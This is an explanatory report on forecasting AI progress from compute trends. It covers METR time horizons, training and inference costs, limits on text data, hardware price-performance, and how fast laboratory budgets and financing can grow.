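Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Capabilities Index, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. On all three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to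 submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained their models for such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The three measures that agree are less independent than they look, because they all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and where AI companies have concentrated their training.

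### METR's time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. METR estimates it by timing people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the same tasks to the model. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In METR's original trend, the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, which raises yearly growth from about 3-fold to 11-fold.

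METR's recent time-horizon estimates are very imprecise. The range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the method needs some tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the set. The next record-holder, Claude Mythos Preview, reached about 16 hours, which *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) describes as the upper edge of the range METR could then measure. In November 2026 METR published results from a revised set of tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the revised set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. The full title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that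 these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing has proved more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it may come from a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

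Even when the doubling time is steady, some doublings can be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth around 2024 may have come from models moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

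Measuring at a 50% success rate also overstates what the models can do reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short time to measure a trend, but the data come from the kind of work that forecasters want to know about.

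### Why GPT-5 needed less training

None of these trends isolates the effect of compute, since algorithms and training methods changed at the same time. Eight text-only Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months in 2024, allow a cleaner test. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and methods can't have improved much in that time, so differences between the models mostly reflect scale. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used these models to estimate how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times its pre-training compute should be. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was such a model, and it performed at least as well as estimated.

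More compute still produced more capable systems, but OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve them. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. In post-training, developers make it useful, and since late 2024 they have relied heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as code that has to pass a test, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way learn to reason at length, which increases the computation needed each time someone uses them (called inference).

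Each whole-numbered GPT before GPT-5 used about a hundred times the compute of the one before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses illustrative costs to explain how this was possible. Suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With newer post-training methods, $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pre-training to the same level. OpenAI could also have applied these methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but that would have taken experiments, training data and time it didn't have while competing with Anthropic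 and others.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. This is a problem for a forecast that starts from the largest run, because it would have counted a lot of compute that didn't produce the best models. Following the leading models instead would have shown ability rising while training compute hardly increased.

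Effective compute can account for some of this. A tenfold saving in pre-training counts as a tenfold algorithmic gain, worth one year of growth at G = 10. But it is a one-time gain, like the windfall described earlier, and a forecaster who treats it as part of the yearly trend will expect a similar discovery every year. Reinforcement learning can also grow quickly only while it uses a small share of total compute. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI cites, it matches pre-training in eight months. After that, scaling it further requires increasing the whole compute budget, which is why Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute again.

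The final training run is also becoming a less reliable guide to the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Even the size of a single run can be ambiguous. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, it isn't obvious whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

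Evidence from inside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. METR examined the company's research for eleven weeks and reported in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models on a version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic was using more compute, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes, and its earlier progress may well have depended on increases in compute. But a formula that converts training compute into ability at a fixed rate would not have predicted the speed-up.

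### The bill for inference

Toby Ord draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same shift. He argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pre-training stalled, and that reinforcement learning and inference became the main sources of progress. He thinks reinforcement learning is a poor replacement for pre-training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that reinforcement learning must be scaled up about 10,000 times to match the gain from scaling up inference 100 times.

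Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take two successive 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times the compute. If reinforcement learning starts at $2 million, that is $20 billion. Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which a company pays for at every use, whereas it pays for training once.

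Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that inference is often the cheaper way to improve a score, but argues that Ord concludes too much from this. Ord read his slopes from a few points on an OpenAI chart, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. In another study, at much smaller scales, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope for reinforcement learning.

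A given AI ability soon gets cheaper to use. To reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year, though it warns that small models trained to imitate large ones may look better on benchmarks than they are.

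At that rate, a human-level system that cost 100 times too much to run would become affordable in two to three years. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a delay between the first such system and its wide use, but not a good reason to think wide use will never come. Forecasts based only on training compute omit this delay.

### How much text is left

Pre-training needs text as well as compute. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but training on it repeatedly can provide the benefit of up to five times as much data. Together, these adjustments leave the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

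The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would grow fortyfold in a little over four years, so the median date for using up the stock of text is 2028. The full range is 2026 to 2032, or slightly earlier if developers keep training small models on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the stock of 400 trillion tokens is enough for a run of about 5e28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of the 2025 run in the worked example. The "1e30" run in that example is just within this limit, because better algorithms reduce the actual compute it needs to 3e28 FLOP. If the requirement is 1e33, the final run uses about 1.4e30 actual FLOP and needs over 2,000 trillion tokens, five times the stock. The data limit is therefore mostly a problem for forecasters who think human-level AI needs a great deal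 of compute.

A developer who reached the limit could keep adding parameters, but by the corrected Chinchilla formula, even an arbitrarily large model would remove only a little over half of the remaining error. More data would have to come from other sources. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the images on the web are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and the video to 1,350 trillion. They also cite experiments in which repeating text and adding computer code made up for losing up to 75% of the text.

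Synthetic data, which models write, has so far been useful mainly for making good models cheaper. A leading model writes out its reasoning, and developers train a smaller model to imitate it. This doesn't show that a larger model can learn as much from machine-written text as from new human text. Reinforcement learning has done more to postpone the shortage of human text, because a model can learn from a checker that grades its attempts instead of from human examples. It allowed models to improve in mathematics and programming while pre-training grew slowly. But it needs good problems and realistic practice environments, and Epoch AI lists the supply of these among the things that could limit further growth.

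### Whether language models are the right thing to scale

The magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, doesn't consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves, and that a machine has to learn this by predicting what will happen in it. If he is right, no amount of text will be enough, and R in the formula is infinite for language models, though not necessarily for other designs.

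Current systems are harder to dismiss than the ones he first criticized, because they no longer learn only by predicting text. According to 80,000 Hours, AI helped settle a mathematical problem in 2026 that had been open for 87 years. This is strong evidence against the view that these systems only repeat what people have written. It is little evidence of how well they can deal with the physical world, because mathematics doesn't require that ability.

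Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, accepts that the systems have improved, but in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* he credits much of the recent gain to conventional software around the model, such as programs that run its code and check the results. If he is right, some of the progress that forecasters attribute to compute came from engineering, and another trillion dollars of chips would buy less progress than the trend suggests.

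METR's November 2026 tests included work that no program can easily check. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters less for automating coding, which is mostly work that a test can check, than for automating science, which also requires deciding what is worth studying.

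## How much training 200 billion dollars buys

Suppose that larger training runs keep producing more capable systems, and that someone spends $200 billion on a single run. The sum is an illustration, but companies now spend this much. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Amazon planned to invest about $220 billion that year, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to invest $195 billion to $205 billion. How much training the money buys depends heavily on whether the buyer owns the chips or rents them.

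### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

**total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds**

Forecasters usually count chips in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, which can do up to 9.89e14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Utilization is the fraction of that peak that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

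Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. If the run used 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, it took 173 million chip-hours and cost about $350 million. At 40% utilization, it performed about 2.5e26 FLOP.

The calculations below also use 40%, which is generous. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and less for reinforcement learning. However, training in 8-bit arithmetic raises the peak speed, by about half in their figures.

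### Buying the chips

Assume first that the buyer builds data centres at $40,000 per H100-equivalent and trains for 100 days.

1. $200 billion divided by $40,000 is 5 million H100-equivalents.
2. At 9.89e14 FLOP per second each, their combined peak is 4.9e21 FLOP per second.
3. At 40% utilization, they achieve 2.0e21.
4. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run performs about 1.7e28 FLOP.

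That is 34 times the 5e26 FLOP in the earlier example. Five million H100-equivalents is about as much computing capacity as Google owned at the end of 2025.

The price of $40,000 per H100-equivalent covers the whole data centre, including buildings, cooling and power equipment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents in 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 917,000 per gigawatt. At that ratio, each H100-equivalent costs about $41,000. OpenAI was still using some older chips, so a data centre full of the newest ones should fit more computing power into a gigawatt and cost less per H100-equivalent.

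Prices have since risen. The Signal (2026), a newsletter, relays a report in The Information that Nvidia's main systems were going up by about 17% in August 2026, adding at least $5 billion to the cost of a gigawatt. With that increase, an H100-equivalent costs about $47,000 and the run shrinks to 1.5e28 FLOP. Electricity and other running costs come to only about $1.3 billion for the 100 days, at Epoch AI's figure of $0.9 billion per gigawatt per year.

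### Renting them

At $2 an hour, $200 billion rents 100 billion chip-hours. With the same chips and utilization, that is 1.4e29 FLOP, more than eight times what the buyer gets by building.

The gap is this large because the owner pays for a chip's entire working life, while the run uses only 100 days of it. Renting 5 million chips for 100 days would cost $24 billion. The owner spends $200 billion on the same run but still has the data centres afterwards. If the data centres stay in use for 2.3 years, they will also have performed 1.4e29 FLOP.

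The rented run would be hard to carry out, though. Using 100 billion chip-hours in 100 days takes about 42 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The buyer would need about three times the world's working supply. If the supply triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, there may be just enough by the end of the year, but only if the buyer can rent all of it.

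Nobody could rent 42 million chips at $2 an hour either. Rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is demand from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose combined share of the world's working AI chips was only 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If the price had been $2 before that increase, it would now be $2.60, and $200 billion would buy 1.1e29 FLOP. Demand for 42 million chips would raise the price much further.

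The buyer could rent fewer chips for longer, such as 5 million for 2.3 years. But if algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.5-fold, the same budget would buy about 30 times as much effective compute by the end of that run, so the buyer would do better to wait and then start a shorter one.

### Two dates for one budget

Suppose human-level AI requires 1e30 FLOP with the algorithms of late 2026. If the budget stays at $200 billion, only better algorithms and hardware can make up the shortfall. At the rates just mentioned, effective compute grows 3 × 1.5 = 4.5-fold a year. The table shows how long it would take to reach the requirement under each reading of the budget.

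| How the $200 billion is spent | Training compute (FLOP) | Shortfall from 1e30 | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centres, $40,000 per H100-equivalent | 1.7e28 | 59-fold | 2.7 |
| Own data centres, $47,000 per H100-equivalent | 1.5e28 | 69-fold | 2.8 |
| Rented chips, $2 an hour | 1.4e29 | 7-fold | 1.3 |
| Rented chips, $2.60 an hour | 1.1e29 | 9-fold | 1.5 |

At the lower prices, the owner can afford the run in mid-2029 and the renter in early 2028, a difference of 1.4 years with the same budget and requirement. The recent price rises shift the dates by only one or two months. Halving the utilization to 20% would delay the date in every row by about five and a half months.

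The renter's date still depends on whether enough chips are available to rent. By early 2028, hardware would be cheap enough to rent about 70 million H100-equivalents for 100 days with $200 billion. If the world's supply kept tripling every year, that would be roughly half to two-thirds of all the AI chips in operation. The owner's date is therefore more realistic, although it charges the whole cost of the data centres to a single run.

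If the 1e30 refers instead to the algorithms of mid-2025, as in the earlier worked example, every wait is about a year shorter.

### What else a laboratory pays for

Under both readings, all the money goes to one successful training run. But AI companies also pay for staff, experiments, and the computation their customers use. Epoch AI has compiled the spending of three of these companies.

| Company and period | Total spending | R&D compute | Serving customers | Staff and other |
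|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 38% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because Epoch AI worked them out from press reports of the company's projections.

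R&D compute covers much more than the final run, which produces a finished model. Developers also use it to test ideas in smaller runs, generate synthetic data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated the share spent on final runs. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the R&D compute bill from stock market filings, estimated the FLOP in the released models, and converted the FLOP into dollars using a range of prices and utilization rates. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. At OpenAI in 2024 the share was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion.

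The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. That 12% is an understatement, because the R&D spending still includes the experiments behind those models. All three figures are shares of spending. The final run's share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

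When the two sets of figures are combined, final runs come to about 10% of MiniMax's spending and about 7% of Z.ai's. They come to about 4% of Anthropic's, if its final runs took the same share of R&D compute as OpenAI's. A laboratory with a total budget of $200 billion would therefore spend between $8 billion and $20 billion on final runs. At $2.60 an hour, that buys 4.4e27 to 1.1e28 FLOP if it all goes into one run. This lengthens the wait for 1e30 FLOP from 1.5 years to between 3.0 and 3.6 years.

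A run of that size is at least practical. It would occupy 1.3 to 3.2 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, and OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its computing about evenly that year between R&D and serving customers.

A company that follows the leaders can skip some experiments and put more of its money into the final run, because it can read what others publish and train on the output of their models. Denain and Wu suggest this as a possible reason for MiniMax's higher share, but Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Whoever trains the first human-level AI will have nobody to copy, so a government that put $150 billion of its $200 billion into a single run would be risking it on methods that nobody had tested at anything like that scale.

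The correction applies only to forecasts that start from a total budget. The general formula starts from the size of an actual training run, which already excludes experiments and salaries.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

The waits above assume that the hardware performance a dollar buys rises 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI measured this trend in August 2026, using the sales and prices of 24 kinds of AI chip. For each quarter since the start of 2023, it divided the combined peak performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them. This ratio grew by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling about every 1.7 years.

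Three years is a short period, but a longer comparison also gives 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, making it about 37 times as cost-effective. Epoch AI uses a lower historical figure of about 30% in its work on the laboratories' share of compute. Using 30% instead of 50% would lengthen the owner's wait from 2.7 years to 3.0.

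Price-performance improves in bursts. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. A forecast based on the first period alone would have been far too low, and one based on the second far too high. The long-term rate is more useful for forecasting several years ahead than for forecasting next year.

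Epoch AI's figures cover only the price of the chip or module. A new data centre also needs buildings, cooling and power equipment, which get cheaper per FLOP mainly because each generation of chips does more computation with the same electricity. OpenAI's computing power per gigawatt rose about 1.4-fold in 2025, slightly less than the growth in price-performance, so the cost per FLOP of a complete data centre probably falls a little more slowly than that of its chips.

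Some buyers also get much more for their money than others. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Much of the difference is Nvidia's profit margin, which most other companies pay. Google designs its own chips and pays only what its manufacturing partners charge. If Google and a company that buys from Nvidia each spent $200 billion, Google would probably get a considerably larger training run.

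The hourly price of renting compute rose 30% in 2026, reversing the trend. The forecast assumes that a dollar buys 50% more compute that year, so renters get about half the compute it assumes. If that gap never closed, it would delay the date by a little over five months. Higher rents may not last, since they encourage companies to build more data centres.

### The Moore's law objection

According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a more basic criticism of Cotra's report, which is that the whole model rests on the assumption that Moore's law will continue indefinitely. If computing keeps getting cheaper without limit, any finite amount of it eventually becomes affordable, even enough to rerun evolution. The biological anchors would then add little to the forecaster's initial assumption.

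Nostalgebraist supported this with numbers from Cotra's model. Under her hardware assumptions, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is 78%. If hardware stops improving after a further gain of less than a thousandfold, the chance is 52%. If hardware never improves again, the chance is 34%, and that figure depends on her forecast of algorithmic progress, which she had researched little.

Defenders of the model point out that hardware has to improve by about seven orders of magnitude to raise the probability from 34% to 78%. Cotra's model spreads its probability over roughly twenty orders of magnitude, so each one adds around five or six percentage points. A tenfold gain from algorithms or spending would add just as much. The defenders therefore see Moore's law as one large input among several.

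Alexander gives two replies of his own. The first is that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that a model can still be useful once we grant them. This isn't very convincing, because the model's date depends partly on the rate of hardware improvement but not on the chance of a meteor. His second reply, that human-level AI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, is better, but it will persuade only people who already expect human-level AI soon.

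Alexander also tested Cotra's model in 2022. In *Biological Anchors*, he assumed that the price of computation would halve every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, cut the maximum spending to a tenth, and changed several other inputs. The median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but one of his other changes was to make algorithms improve faster, which offset part of the slowdown in hardware. He called Cotra's 2.5 years "overly rosy", but since 2023 the price has halved every 1.7 years.

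How much the objection matters depends on how far away the target is. The next table uses the owner's run of 1.7e28 FLOP and compares the usual hardware trend with no further improvement.

| Required compute (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) | Wait if hardware improves 1.5× a year | Hardware improvement over that wait | Wait if hardware stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e30 | 2.7 years | 3-fold | 3.7 years |
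| 1e33 | 7.3 years | 19-fold | 10.0 years |
| 1e36 | 11.9 years | 120-fold | 16.3 years |

The forecast in the first row needs only a threefold improvement, not much more than one strong chip generation provides, so Nostalgebraist's criticism has little force against it. The criticism is much stronger against Karnofsky's expectation that developers will be able to afford a rerun of evolution by 2100, because that requires computation to keep getting cheaper for decades after spending has stopped growing quickly.

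The table also treats hardware progress and spending as independent, although they are partly linked because chip makers pay for their research out of sales. One buyer can hold its budget at $200 billion and still get better chips every year, because other customers are paying for their development. If all the large buyers stopped increasing their budgets at once, Nvidia and its competitors would have less new money for research, and price-performance would probably improve more slowly.

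## How fast budgets can grow, and what a slowdown does to the date

We can calculate what a fixed budget of $200 billion buys at current prices, but most compute-based forecasts assume that budgets keep rising. Genewein and colleagues' growth rate for effective compute is 11.25-fold a year, and spending contributes a factor of 2.5, or 38% on a logarithmic scale. If budgets stopped rising and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. Spending also has the most obvious limit of any factor, since nobody can spend more than the world produces.

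### What laboratories spend now

Anthropic's compute bill rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025.

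These bills include the cost of serving customers, but research has taken a growing share. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic's total compute bill rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the part for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Research spending can grow faster than the total only for a limited time, because its share can't exceed 100%.

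The industry as a whole is growing more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The total computing power of installed chips tripled in 2025, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

### Outgrowing the industry

A laboratory can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Laboratories had plenty of room to do this at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the AI compute in operation. Much of the rest was used to run other companies' models or to select the posts and advertisements that people see on social media.

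Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute. They quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, so their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, the two companies would need every AI chip in the world by mid-2029. They would have trouble getting more chips well before then, because the last ones would belong to companies such as Google and Meta that have profitable uses for them.

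Once the laboratories' share stops rising, they can grow only as fast as the industry. If compute growth falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year instead of 12-fold. A tenfold gain then takes about fourteen months instead of eleven. This mild slowdown assumes that the industry can keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

Quadrupling every year after that point would require total investment in AI chips and data centres to grow about 2.7-fold annually, assuming hardware improves 1.5-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, or about a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

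### Revenue and borrowed money

Customers eventually have to pay for most of this spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If it tripled every year, it would equal the world economy in about six years. This extrapolation is meant to show that either revenue growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the economy, not to forecast revenue.

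Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed. Revenue rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, when it reached $11.56 billion, and about 1.5-fold from the second to the third, when it reached $16.96 billion. Even the slower pace, if sustained for a year, would multiply revenue more than fourfold, enough to keep up with compute spending. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, in which case the company could struggle to pay for the compute it has ordered.

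Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If revenue keeps growing at this pace, it will exceed that annual cost in early 2027. If it stops growing, the five deals alone will cost about 1.5 times Anthropic's revenue.

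Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to forecast demand. Underestimating it is also expensive. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company took $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones. Anthropic gave this as a primary reason for its operating loss that quarter.

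Lenders have been willing to pay for equipment well before the revenue arrives. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that plan.

In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but demanded 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and repaid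 last.

A similar arrangement raised about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Their builders lease them to Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

This is convincing for the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about the end of the decade, because 87% of the chip debt depends on Broadcom's promise. Investors lent $4.5 billion on their trust in Anthropic alone, which is small next to Anthropic's commitments.

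The richest backers are also running short of spare cash. Epoch AI compared capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) with the cash that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle generate from their businesses. The spending has grown about 70% a year and the cash about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft's would do so around 2028, and Oracle's already has. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. These companies are still profitable and can borrow or sell shares, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion from share sales.

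Financial analysts expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies spending $416 billion in 2025, $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If that happens, the compute these companies add each year will grow only as fast as hardware improves. However, analysts raised their estimate for 2026 from about $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July 2026, so they may be predicting level spending mostly because they forecast cautiously.

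### Lead times

Some projects take years even when the money is available. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that larger investments take longer to turn into working computers because they require construction as well as purchases.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
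| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new factory for the most advanced chips | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, though they also consider four or eight months plausible. The delay matters because investors don't know what returns to expect, so they prefer to put in some money, wait for the resulting products to sell, and then decide whether to put in more. Longer projects make them wait longer for that evidence.

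OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. Edelman and Ho estimate that longer lead times would push the date to around 2035. The delay is five years, even though the increase is less than a hundredfold, because each round of expansion starts late and then takes longer than the one before.

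That calculation depends heavily on investors waiting for revenue before funding more construction, and they often don't. Lenders financed Anthropic's data centres before the revenue arrived, and its suppliers can work on several sites at once. Construction can also go faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. OpenAI's compute spending has since grown threefold a year, so the predicted slowdown hadn't appeared by late 2026. But no one has yet opened a chip factory as quickly as xAI built Colossus, and the longest delays in the table are still ahead.

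### Power, chips and memory

$200 billion buys 5 million H100-equivalents, which need about 5.5 gigawatts at OpenAI's ratio of chips to electricity. That is almost three times the capacity of all the data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Large American power plants have capacities of 0.1 to 1 gigawatt and have taken two to six years to build.

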